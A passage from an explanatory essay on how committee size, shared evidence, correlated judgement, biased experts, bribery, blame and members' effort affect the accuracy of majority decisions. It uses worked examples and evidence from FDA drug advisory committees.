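A committee can secure independence of interest by choosing members with no financial or career ties to the product, but Condorcet's jury theorem requires independence of judgement, which means that members' mistakes are unrelated. Five outside professors may have no stake in a drug, but if they all read a company dossier that leaves out a side effect, all five will miss it. Two company engineers with a stake in a product may still make unrelated mistakes if they test it separately and by different methods.

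### How a shared file limits accuracy

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider members who have only one shared body of evidence. They imagine an ideal reader who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth. The evidence is misleading if even this reader would reach the wrong answer. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. For a drug, the misleading evidence might be a trial in which, by chance, few patients had the side effect.

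Each member reads the file imperfectly but agrees with the ideal reader more than half the time, and members make their reading mistakes independently. As the committee grows, the majority therefore becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reader, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the file is not misleading.

Suppose the file is misleading 10% of the time, whether or not the product deserves release, and each member has an 80% chance of reading it as the ideal reader would. A member is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The table compares committees of such members with committees whose members are also right 74% of the time but have independent evidence.

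| Members | Right decisions with one shared file | Right decisions with independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| 7 | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| 15 | 89.7% | 97.8% |
| Very many | 90% | 100% |

Adding members makes a committee less likely to misread the file, but when the file itself is misleading, this makes the committee more likely to decide wrongly. A single member then has a 20% chance of being right by misreading the file, while a majority of fifteen has only a 0.4% chance.

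The votes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If F is 0.3 and all members of a very large committee vote for release, the chance that release is right is still only 79%. With fifteen members, a twelve-to-three vote is as convincing as a unanimous one, and a nine-to-six vote already brings the chance to 77%. A decision-maker with a release bar of 0.8 would never release on this committee's advice, however large it was. Dietrich and List similarly argue that if the evidence is not good enough, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

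Better evidence would help more than extra members. Suppose the fifteen members split into three panels of five, and each panel reads a different study. If each study misleads 10% of the time, independently of the others, each panel is right 85.4% of the time and a majority of the three panels is right 94.2% of the time. But if one company designed all three studies in the same way, they might all mislead together.

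Members can also exceed the limit if they have evidence of their own, such as the toxicologist's memory of a similar compound. Courts forbid jurors to use such outside knowledge, which is one reason Dietrich and List think their model fits juries.

They treat the chance of misleading evidence as fixed, but a biased expert can choose it. In the example with F = 0.45 and p = 0.7, the wide report misleads 19% of the time, which is why committees of any size were right only 80.7% of the time.

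### When a larger committee does worse

In the example with the 10% chance, members read misleading files as well as they read the others. If some files are harder to read, accuracy can fall as the committee grows. Suppose 60% of files are clear, and each member judges those products correctly 95% of the time. The other 40% are misleading and confusing, and each member judges those products correctly 40% of the time. One member is then right 73.0% of the time, a committee of three 73.6%, and a committee of fifteen 68.5%. A very large committee would be right 60% of the time, because it would be wrong about every product with a confusing file.

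The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition, tendency to competence, that rules this case out. It requires members' accuracy to be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. For example, they must face files they judge correctly 60% of the time at least as often as files they judge correctly 40% of the time. The example with the 10% chance meets this condition, but the one with confusing files does not. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem with a more modest conclusion than Condorcet's, that large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

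Members share more than evidence. The encyclopedia entry lists a common language, concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that affect everyone's judgement. A committee of statisticians who trained in the same department could therefore make the same mistake about three separate studies.

### The effective number of members

Correlation measures how far members tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. A standard rule of thumb converts n members whose votes have correlation r into a smaller number of independent members:

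effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine members with a correlation of 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent members. Adding more members never raises this number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is about 3.3.

The formula measures how much the share of correct votes varies from one product to the next. With independent members, the variance of that share is inversely proportional to n. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so nine correlated members produce as much variation as 2.6 independent ones. The same formula applies when a committee averages several people's estimates of a quantity, such as a rate of side effects. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied estimates with correlated errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of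 independent ones and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

For majority votes, the formula is only an approximation. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains that how often a majority is right depends not only on members' accuracy and the correlation between each pair of votes, but also on the correlations among three or more votes. With nine members, there are 502 correlations, of which 36 are between pairs.

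In each row of the next table except the first, each of nine members is right 70% of the time and every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.3. Their effective number is 2.6, so one might expect their majority to do slightly worse than the majority of three independent members, which would be right 78.4% of the time.

| How the votes are related | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
| Independent votes | 90.1% |
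| For 30% of products all members copy one source, and otherwise they judge separately | 84.1% |
| One file misleads on 19% of products, and members read it correctly 82% of the time | 80.4% |
| For 41% of products the answer is obvious, and for the rest each member is right 49% of the time | 69.1% |

The last committee does no better than a single member would alone. All nine members agree about the obvious products, where one vote would be enough, and their votes on the rest are slightly worse than coin tosses.

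Kaniovski also reports that Ladha (1992) gave an upper limit on the average correlation between votes below which the jury theorem still holds. This limit falls as the committee grows, so new members need to bring new sources of information for the committee to keep improving. Dietrich and List point out that in earlier models of this kind, a large committee still becomes almost certain to be right if the votes are not too highly correlated, whereas a committee that relies on one shared file does not.

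Even the direction of the effect can vary. In one of Kaniovski's two theorems, positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy, and enlarging the committee can also reduce it until the committee reaches a certain size. If each member is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, his formula gives a majority accuracy of 70.8% for three members and 67.8% for five. The other theorem describes a family of cases in which correlation doesn't affect the majority's accuracy.

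### Similar information and the number of votes needed

Similar information can also change whether members are willing to cast an unpopular vote. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, study groups in which everyone benefits from a good decision but only those who vote for it face a downside. One example is a committee that may need to raise interest rates against public opinion. Each member wants the others to cast the unpopular votes.

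A version of their simplest example has two members. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and releasing a good one is worth 1 to each member. A member who votes for release loses 0.4, perhaps through public criticism. Each member recognises a good product only 30% of the time and never mistakes a bad one for good. A member who recognises a good product has to consider whether the other has recognised it too.

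| Chance that the other member also recognises the good product | Gain from voting if one vote is enough | Gain from voting if both votes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (separate information) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 70% (similar information) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A member votes for release only if the gain is more than 0.4. If one vote is enough, separate information works better than similar information, because members with similar information each expect the other to cast it. Similar information works better when both votes are needed, because each member can count on the other's vote.

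Basak and colleagues find the same pattern in larger committees. When a rate rise is warranted, members of a more diverse committee have a stronger incentive to vote for it if few votes are needed, and a weaker one if each vote carries little weight. The same reasoning applies to a release if the unpopular vote is the one against it. If each member has a veto, a single vote is enough to hold the product, so members with different information have more reason to vote against release. These results concern the equilibrium with the most votes for the unpopular option, and members could settle on one with fewer.

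### An honest expert whom everyone hears

Kawamura and Vlaseros study an expert who is more accurate than any one member but less accurate than a large committee whose members all vote by their own signals. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time, each member is right 65% of the time, F is 0.5, and the costs are equal.

Members cannot simply ignore the expert. If everyone else votes by their own signals, a member with the deciding vote learns nothing from their even split. That member should follow the expert, who is right more often than the member's own signal.

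If all members follow the expert, no single vote can change the result, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. The same is true if five of seven members follow the expert, or nine of fifteen, whatever the others do. The committee is then right 80% of the time.

Members can also weigh both sources by dividing up roles. The best number of members to follow the expert depends on how much more the expert knows:

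expert's weight = ln(e/(1 − e)) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

where e is the expert's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. With e = 0.8 and p = 0.65, the weight is 2.24, so the expert's opinion is worth slightly more than two members' signals. Kawamura and Vlaseros round this down and prove that the committee does best if two members always follow the expert and the rest vote by their own signals. No member would gain by switching.

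| Members | Everyone follows the expert | No expert, and everyone votes by own signal | Two follow the expert, and the rest vote by own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| 15 | 80.0% | 88.7% | 90.6% |

Compared with having no expert, following the expert does no harm in a committee of seven but lowers accuracy by almost nine percentage points in a committee of fifteen. Always following the expert would be the best plan only if the expert were right more than about 92% of the time for a committee of seven, or more than about 99% for a committee of fifteen.

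### What people did in the laboratory

Kawamura and Vlaseros tested which equilibrium people choose in an experiment with 174 participants at the University of Edinburgh. Committees of seven or fifteen had to say whether a prize was in a blue or a yellow box. Each participant had a private signal that was right 65% of the time. In half of the sessions, everyone also saw an expert signal that was right 70% of the time, and the instructions stated both percentages.

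The expert was only slightly more accurate than a single member, so the best plan was for one member to follow the expert and everyone else to vote according to their own signals. Kawamura and Vlaseros chose these numbers so that blindly following the expert would make the group's decisions worse. Members could not talk to each other. The same people stayed together for 60 rounds, and after each round they saw the right answer and the number of votes for each colour.

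| Result | Seven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the expert when their own signal disagreed | 65% | 68% |
| Should have done so in the two better equilibria | 6% to 14% | 3% to 7% |
| Committee decisions that matched the expert signal | 97.8% | 100% |
| Right decisions with the expert | 73.9% | 67.8% |
| Right decisions without the expert | 70.0% | 82.8% |

The expert made little difference to the committees of seven. Without the expert, their members voted against their own signals about 15% of the time, which lowered accuracy from a possible 79.7% to 70.0%. The committees of fifteen did much worse with the expert than without.

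Some of that gap was bad luck, because the expert signal was right in only 67.8% of rounds instead of 70%. A comparison within the same committees avoids this problem. If members of the fifteen-person committees with an expert had all voted by their own signals, they would have been right 86.7% of the time, 19 percentage points more than they actually were. The statistical test is less reliable than it looks, because it treats every round as a separate observation although only three fifteen-person committees took part in each condition.

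When the expert's signal disagreed with their own, about a quarter of participants almost always followed the expert, while ten of the 87 who saw an expert signal followed their own more than three-quarters of the time. Participants were more likely to follow the expert if the expert had been right the last time the two signals disagreed. The committees did not move towards either of the better equilibria over sixty rounds of practice.

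Some participants may have followed the expert because they reasoned poorly. Once enough of them did, even a careful member could not change the result by voting differently, so members could keep following the expert even if they started doing so by mistake.

Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest telling only a few members what the expert thinks. If two of fifteen members heard the expert in the example with 80% accuracy, the committee would be right 90.6% of the time, and the members could not all follow the expert. The proposal depends on the expert being honest. If the two members trusted an expert who recommended every product, the committee would release 28% of bad products, compared with 11% if nobody heard the expert.

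### Voting after biased advice

*Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with a sender who could be biased, unlike the expert in Edinburgh, who had no stake in the decision. The experiment had 432 participants in Vienna, and the main results come from 144 of them. In each round, a sender who knew the truth advised three voters and was free to lie. Two voters had the same interests, and the third had the opposite ones. The sender sided with the two voters two-thirds of the time and with the third otherwise.

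At first, the sender could tell the two voters different things, and they did not know whose side the sender was on. They acted on an opposed sender's message 77% of the time, although only 42% of those messages were true. When the experimenters revealed the sender's interests, the voters acted on an opposed sender's message about 42% of the time, although theory predicted that they never would. They also relied more on senders who shared their interests, and their choices went against their own interests 21% of the time, down from 43%.

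Revealing an opposed sender's interests was not enough alone to protect the group. The option that was worse for the two voters still won about half the time. When the sender also had to give everyone the same message, that option won only 30% of the time, mostly because more votes ended in ties. Without disclosure, a single public message made no significant difference when the sender was opposed, and it led to fewer good outcomes when the sender was on the two voters' side.

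Other experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Van Gils and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, in which disclosure helped people discount biased messages, and a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues, in which disclosure could make advisers less honest. In the Vienna experiment, opposed senders did not become less honest towards the two voters. Outside the laboratory, Carrella and colleagues found in 2025 that warning people about targeted political advertisements did little to make them less persuasive.

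Unlike members of a release committee, the Vienna voters had no private signals, and each was paid for his or her own choice regardless of which option won, so they had no reason to consider whether their vote would decide the outcome. An opposed sender in Vienna always wanted the opposite of what the two voters wanted, whereas an expert who always wants release agrees with the members about good products. An experiment by Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), which van Gils and colleagues also describe, is closer to verifiable disclosure. Its voters could share news reports that nobody could fake, and bias in the news sources still led the groups to make worse decisions.

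## Members' ties, careers and effort

Most of the models so far assume that members want only the right decision. Real members may also hope for a job with the company, fear blame if a release goes wrong, or have little time to read the file. Adding members makes it more expensive to buy a release, but also gives each member more reason to avoid blame and to leave the reading to others.

### The price of a vote

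*A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) studies an expert who can offer members money, gifts or future jobs in return for releasing a product. Economists call this capture. All members in the model know the product's true value, so a single member would be enough without bribery.

Suppose a product's value to the public is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and release would earn the expert 10. The expert does not know the product's value. One member decides alone and treats each unit of bribe as worth two units of public value. If the expert promises to pay 2.5 upon release, the member will release any product worth more than −5, which is 75% of products. The expert then keeps 7.5 from each release, or 5.6 on average across all products, compared with 5 without a bribe.

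Now suppose two members must both agree. The expert has to promise 2.5 to each to get the same result, and would earn only 3.75 on average. Smaller bribes don't pay either, so the expert offers none. If all members are equally easy to bribe and every vote is necessary for release, bribery stops paying once the committee has at least

μ × v / S members,

where μ is the public value a member would give up for one unit of bribe, v is the expert's gain from release and S is the largest possible public value. In the example, this is 2 × 10 / 10 = 2. The second member adds no information and only raises the price.

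The protection depends on how many votes the expert needs, so a committee of three that decides by majority is no safer than two members who must agree. It may be much less safe. Name-Correa and Yildirim cite Dal Bó's 2007 result that an outsider can capture a committee for nothing if votes are public and the rule is not unanimity. The outsider promises a large payment to any member whose vote for release is decisive. All members then vote for release, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider pays nobody.

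Differences between members also help deter bribery, because under unanimity the expert has to win over the member who is hardest to bribe. If v equals S and every member has a μ of 25, deterrence takes 25 members. In an example where μ averages 25 but varies widely, five are enough.

Bribery costs the expert even more when the committee's membership is secret. If the appointing body secretly picks one member from two candidates, a bribe of 2.5 to one of them reaches the actual member only half of the time. The expert must still pay it after any release, because the bribed candidate can claim to have been on the committee. The chance of release rises only to 62.5%, and the expert earns 4.7, less than without the bribe. In the example with five members, three anonymous members would be enough if the expert knew only that they came from a pool of nine to twelve people.

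Keeping the committee's size secret as well as its members' names can backfire, because the expert will suspect that the appointing body has saved money by using fewer members, and some bribery may continue. Name-Correa and Yildirim therefore favour announcing the size but not the names, if the appointing body can credibly commit to the size. Olympic figure skating and boxing have used a similar system, in which a computer randomly selects which judges' marks count.

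Requiring members to justify votes for release works because bad products are harder to defend. Suppose a member who defends a bad release loses one unit for each unit of public harm. With the bribe of 2.5, a single member then releases only products worth more than −2.5, instead of those worth more than −5, and bribery is again unprofitable.

Threats are harder to deter than bribes because the expert has to carry them out only if the committee doesn't release the product. If the expert could also make threats worth up to 10 in total, it would take four members instead of two to remove the temptation. An expert who knows the product's value is even more dangerous, because they pay only for bad products and only as much as it takes to get each one released. In the example, two members would then release every bad product, and even 20 would release those worth between −1 and 0. Name-Correa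 and Yildirim accordingly find that a committee should be larger when the expert is informed.

### Blame for a release that goes wrong

After the blood-pressure drug Posicor caused more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out the advisers who had voted for it. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2013), in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, study how the risk of such blame affects votes. Every member gains W from a correct release and loses C from a false one, and those who voted for a false release lose a further K. A hold brings nobody any gain or loss. A member therefore votes for release only if

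W × P(pivotal and release is right) − C × P(pivotal and release is wrong) ≥ K × P(the committee makes a false release).

The left side matters only when the member's vote decides the outcome, which happens less often as the committee grows. The right side may stay almost the same, because the member shares the blame whether or not the vote was decisive.

How quickly this becomes a problem depends on the evidence. The table uses the earlier example, in which a shared file misleads 10% of the time and members read it correctly 80% of the time, so each is right 74% of the time. With F at 0.5 and W equal to C, it shows how large K can be, as a share of C, before members with favourable signals stop voting according to them under majority rule.

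| Members | One shared file | Independent evidence, equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108% | 157% |
| 7 | 41% | 142% |
| 15 | 5% | 132% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 127% |

With 31 members, one vote decides the outcome about once in 5,600 cases. But a member who votes for release after a favourable signal has an 8% chance of sharing the blame for a release that the file wrongly supported, so even very slight blame is enough to deter the member from voting for release.

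Midjord and colleagues prove that as such a committee grows, its chance of releasing anything falls to zero, however small K is. The 2015 version of *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* shows that small amounts of blame do no harm if members' evidence is independent. In that case, a large committee that votes well almost never makes a false release, so its members have almost no blame to avoid.

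Talking before the vote solves the problem only if the committee also requires unanimity. Under majority rule, members who agree that a product deserves release would each prefer that the others vote for it. Some may exaggerate their favourable evidence to persuade colleagues to take the risk. Under unanimity, no member can benefit from a good release while leaving others to take the blame, so members have no reason to mislead one another. Breitmoser and Valasek (2024), in *Strategic communication in committees with expressive payoffs*, likewise find that accountability for individual votes prevents honest discussion under majority rule and that unanimity reduces the problem.

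Each member of a larger committee might receive less blame. The result still holds if blame per member shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the committee's size, but the proof does not cover the case where members split the blame equally.

Midjord and colleagues studied 174 meetings of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees. In a simple regression, each additional member was associated with a 1.3% lower likelihood that a member would vote for approval. This fits the theory, but committees sometimes invite extra specialists. If they do so more often for doubtful drugs, the same pattern would appear even if members did not fear blame.

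*Counting on my vote not counting* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the more general idea that personal motives matter more when a vote is less likely to decide the outcome. Participants voted on a charitable donation that would cost all of them money. The results fit a model in which people who enjoy voting for a good cause do so more often when the committee is larger or the voting rule is stricter, because their votes are then less likely to cost them anything.

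Blame can make committees too willing to release a product as well as too cautious. In the published version, *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*, Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek (2017) assume that members are also blamed for opposing a product that proves beneficial. If members' evidence is independent, the committee then releases too often. If the shared evidence can mislead, the committee may release too often or too rarely, depending on which kind of blame is greater. In related work, Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer report that rewarding members whose votes turn out to be right is not generally enough to correct this. The rewards also have to depend on what the committee decided and whether it was right.

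### Looking competent

In the blame model, the public learns whether a release was a mistake. But often nobody finds out for years, so outsiders have to judge members by what they decided. Visser and Swank (2007) show in *On Committees of Experts* that members who want to seem well informed then favour whichever decision looked less attractive at the start.

In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) tested a version with two members. Release brings 110 or −120 with equal probability, so without further evidence it loses 5 on average. Each member has a two-thirds chance of being able. Able members always receive a correct signal and the others receive a random one, but members do not know which kind they are. They can share their signals before voting, and release requires both to vote for it.

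If the signals conflict, release loses 5 on average and the members should hold. Conflicting signals also mean that at least one member is not able. Outsiders who expect release only after two favourable signals should put each member's chance of being able at 77% after a release and 61% after a hold. In the experiment, each percentage point was worth one unit of pay, so members with conflicting signals could give up 5 to gain 16 by releasing. Theory predicts that they would release a third of the time. Outsiders who allowed for this would put the two chances only 5 points apart, and the gain from releasing would then exactly offset the loss.

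The experiment had 282 participants, half of whom rated the others. As predicted, committees received higher ratings after a release. But committees whose pay depended on the ratings made no more false releases after conflicting signals than committees whose pay did not. The experiment therefore confirms that a bold decision can improve a committee's reputation, but it does not show that this leads members to make worse decisions.

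Some participants also had to tell the raters how confident they were. About half of the members made statements that depended on their signals, and raters gave higher ratings to those who expressed more confidence. In theory, raters should ignore such statements when members' pay depends on the ratings, because everyone would claim to be confident. But ratings reflected members' true ability considerably better when raters saw the statements as well as the decision.

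Visser and Swank predict that members will also hide disagreements from outsiders. Publishing the discussion may not prevent this. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) predict that committees forced to be transparent will hold private meetings beforehand. They examine the committee that sets American interest rates.

### Publishing the number of conflicts

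Concern for reputation can also counteract a member's ties. Some members of drug advisory committees have consulted for the company whose drug they assess, and the usual choice is between publishing those ties and keeping them confidential. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, propose keeping names on the votes but publishing only the number of members with ties in each direction, after all votes are final.

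Suppose ten members vote, five with ties that favour release and five with ties that favour a hold. If eight vote for release, at least three voted against their own ties. In the model, members do this only when their evidence supports it, so the result is informative even though nobody knows who they were. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for a given set of votes, an outsider learns as much about the product from the count as from the full list of names and ties.

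Publishing only the count of members' ties also gives members a stronger incentive to follow their evidence. When the committee is large and members rarely vote against their own ties, such a vote improves a member's reputation four times as much if ties are secret as if they are public by name, and five times as much if only the count is public. When a member's tie is named, outsiders will blame a wrong vote on the tie instead of on poor judgement. Secrecy removes that excuse, and publishing the count also lets outsiders use each unusual vote to revise their guesses about who has which tie.

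The proposal remains theoretical. It requires an auditor to verify members' ties, and outsiders must not be able to infer them. The main version also assumes that the truth about the product eventually comes out and that members do not discuss the case before voting. Even under these conditions, the model has another equilibrium in which every member votes according to their ties.

### Who reads the file

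The quality of members' votes depends on the work they put in. Suppose F is 0.5, and a member who reads the file gets a signal with p = 0.7, while one who does not read it votes at random. The effort of reading lowers a member's utility by 0.04, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1 more to that member than a wrong one.

Reading raises the chance of a correct vote by 0.2, but this helps only if the vote is pivotal. On a committee of three whose other members both read and vote by their signals, a vote is pivotal 42% of the time, so reading is worth 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084. On a committee of seven, it is worth only 0.037, which is less than the effort of reading, so the members would not all read. The table shows what happens if each member reads with the same probability, chosen so that nobody would gain by changing it.

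| Members | Value of reading if all others read | Average number who read | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 0.084 | 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 0.053 | 5 | 83.7% |
| 7 | 0.037 | 6.5 | 85.5% |
| 9 | 0.027 | 6.2 | 80.6% |
| 15 | 0.012 | 3.0 | 62.6% |
| 17 | 0.010 | 0 | 50.0% |

Once a committee has seven members, adding more reduces both the number and the share who do the reading. Newman (2023) explains in *Do Larger Committees make Better Majority Decisions with Costly Expert Information?* that Mukhopadhaya found this pattern in 2003. In 2004, Persico showed that the best committee size is limited, however many votes release requires.

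The example may exaggerate the danger. If five of seventeen members agreed to do the reading and the others formed pairs that always cast opposite votes, the committee would be right 83.7% of the time. Koriyama and Szentes also found that oversized committees do little worse than the best ones, which suggests a smaller loss.

The same problem can prevent a committee from getting outside advice. In an example from Newman's student paper, nine members can commission a report that is right 95% of the time, but only if at least five of them share the cost. Without the report, the majority would be right 62% of the time. One member's contribution matters only if exactly four others contribute, which happens at most 27% of the time. So no member would pay more than about 0.09, even though the report would be worth 0.33 to each. A single decision-maker with a signal that is right 55% of the time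 would pay up to 0.40.

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2020), in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, ask how payments could encourage members to work harder. If the appointing body can verify members' effort and everyone who benefits shares the cost equally, one member is best unless the cost of greater precision rises very steeply. If it cannot verify effort, it can pay members according to the margin of the vote. Well-informed members tend to agree, so a member who expects colleagues to study the file has a reason to study it too. This requires at least three members, but the committee should be small. Paying for agreement is risky when a biased expert is present, because members who all followed the expert without reading anything would also agree. Gersbach and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that members always vote by their own signals.

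Gersbach and colleagues report that Martinelli reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2006. In his model, voters choose how much to learn, and a large group can be right with high probability even though each person learns very little. This holds if learning a little takes almost no effort. Suppose a precision of 0.5 + x requires effort of 4x³. A member then needs effort of 0.032 to reach a precision of 0.7, but only 0.0005 to reach 0.55. A single member would be right 79% of the time and a majority of five 78% of the time. With 101 members, each would be right only 56% of the time, but the majority would be right 88% of the time. With 1,001 members, the majority would be right 94% of the time. The result therefore gives more reason for optimism about elections than about committees of ordinary size, and none if members must read a long file before they learn anything.

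Committee members who don't learn a product's value can still help protect against bribery. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that if learning the value takes effort and release requires a unanimous vote, only one member learns it and the others vote for release, which leaves the decision to that member. The appointing body still wants the others on the committee because their presence keeps the expert from knowing whom to bribe. Akkar argues for a single strict decider but does not consider bribery.

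### Choosing biased members

An appointing body can sometimes get better decisions from members who care too much about their own specialty. *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020) studies members who can each judge only one feature of a product, such as its safety or usefulness. Unbiased members care equally about all the features, while fully biased members care only about the one they judge. The appointing body cares about the average across features but is more reluctant than the members to change the status quo.

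Suppose five members privately score their own features, and each score is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Members want release if the scores of the features they care about average more than 0, while the appointing body wants an average of at least 0.2. Each member votes for release if their own score is above a cut-off. The table compares the cut-offs members would use with the one the appointing body would choose for them.

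| Votes needed for release | Cut-off of unbiased members | Cut-off of fully biased members | Cut-off the appointing body wants | Best members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | Unbiased |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | No difference |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | Fully biased |
| 5 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.33 | Partly biased |

If two votes are enough, a member is pivotal only when three of the other four vote to hold. This suggests that the other features are poor, so an unbiased member demands a higher score, which is what the appointing body wants. If release needs four votes, a member is pivotal only when three of the other four vote for release. An unbiased member then becomes too lenient, while a fully biased one ignores what the other votes suggest. If release needs all five votes, the rule already blocks so many products that the appointing body wants members to demand a somewhat lower score,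 but not as low as unbiased members would accept.

These results support appointing committed specialists under some voting rules, but not appointing people with ties to the product's maker, because the biased members in the model favour their own specialty rather than release in general. The model also does not include an expert who could respond to the choice of members.

Uninformed members can play a similar role to biased ones. They vote in whatever way makes their votes least likely to matter, which leaves the decision to the informed members and leads them to vote only on their own evidence. When release requires every vote, or very few, an appointing body that cannot find members with the right degree of bias may therefore prefer that some members know nothing about the product, even though the committee then has less information.

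## Evidence from drug approval committees

When a new drug or medical device is hard to judge, the FDA can ask a committee of outside specialists for advice. The company seeking approval presents its trials, and the members discuss them and vote. Transcripts of the meetings are public. These advisory committees resemble the ones in the models, with the company as the expert. Unlike in the models, FDA staff also present their own review of the product, and the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

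### How a meeting works

Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, describe the procedure, which has five main steps.

1. The company applies for approval after its clinical trials, and FDA staff review the application. The FDA often decides alone, but may call a committee if the trials are complicated or inconclusive.
2. The company and the FDA prepare briefing documents for the members. These cover the trial results, the proposed label and plans for monitoring the product once it is on sale.
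3. The FDA writes the questions for the vote, usually about whether the product works, whether it is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.
4. At the meeting, which usually lasts a day, the company and FDA staff give presentations and answer members' questions. Many meetings also let members of the public speak.
5. The members discuss each question and vote on it. The FDA makes its decision later.

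Members of FDA advisory committees learn about the trials mainly from documents and answers that the company and the FDA provide. Most members are physicians or scientists, but some represent patients or consumers. In 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, the median committee had 15 members, and about half of all participants were temporary.

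The FDA writes the questions its committees vote on, which gives it some influence over the answers. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, it asked whether approval should wait for further trial results. The committees voted to wait, but the FDA approved both drugs before those results were available. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, report these cases and say that the effect of wording on votes still needs study.

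### Which products reach a committee

The FDA chooses which products to send to a committee, and it tends to send the difficult ones. It has also become more selective. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from 59% to 6% over about a decade (Craven 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*).

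This selection makes comparisons over time unreliable. Suppose the FDA sends 40 easy drugs and 60 hard ones to committees, which vote unanimously on all the easy drugs and on 20% of the hard ones, so 52% of votes are unanimous. If the FDA stops sending the easy drugs, the share drops to 20%, even though no member votes differently.

The reasons for the decline are unclear. Daval and colleagues mention the cost of preparing meetings and the possibility that the FDA relies more on its own reviews. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, takes the decline as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that Robert Califf, as FDA commissioner, suggested that committees need not vote at every meeting.

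### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval and colleagues examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare the vote with the FDA's action in 298 cases, and the two matched in 262 (88%). For votes on new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on how long after the vote one measures it.

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
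|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA did not approve after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 22 of the 30 disagreements. By November 2022, there were 25 disagreements, and the FDA was more lenient in 20 of them. Many of the later approvals were based on different facts from those the committee had voted on, because companies often had time to produce new evidence after an unfavourable vote. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to review the new evidence. It held second votes on eight drugs, six of which had lost the first vote. The committee voted in favour of all eight, and the FDA approved them.

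The time limit also helps to explain why an earlier study seems to show the opposite. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and counted only what the FDA did within a year. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than the committee. But for safety measures on products already on sale, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA departed from the advice in 13 of 27 cases and did less than the committee wanted in 12 of them. The FDA was therefore slower than its committees both to approve new products and to restrict existing ones.

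In Daval and colleagues' data on new drugs, the FDA's decisions matched the committees' votes 88% of the time, but this does not prove that the votes influence the FDA. Because 71% of the votes were favourable and the FDA eventually approved 78% of the drugs, votes and decisions would have matched about 62% of the time even if they were unrelated. The actual rate is well above that, but committee members and FDA staff study the same trials and could often reach the same conclusion independently.

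Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA might also arrange committees to support a decision it already favours. It could do this by choosing temporary members who agree with it. In the 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021, the temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the permanent members' recommendation. That difference could easily be due to chance.

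The FDA is more likely to follow a unanimous vote than a divided one. Chan and Markou found that it followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' model of advisory votes, but the same pattern would appear if the unanimous cases were the easiest to decide.

### Voting in turn and voting together

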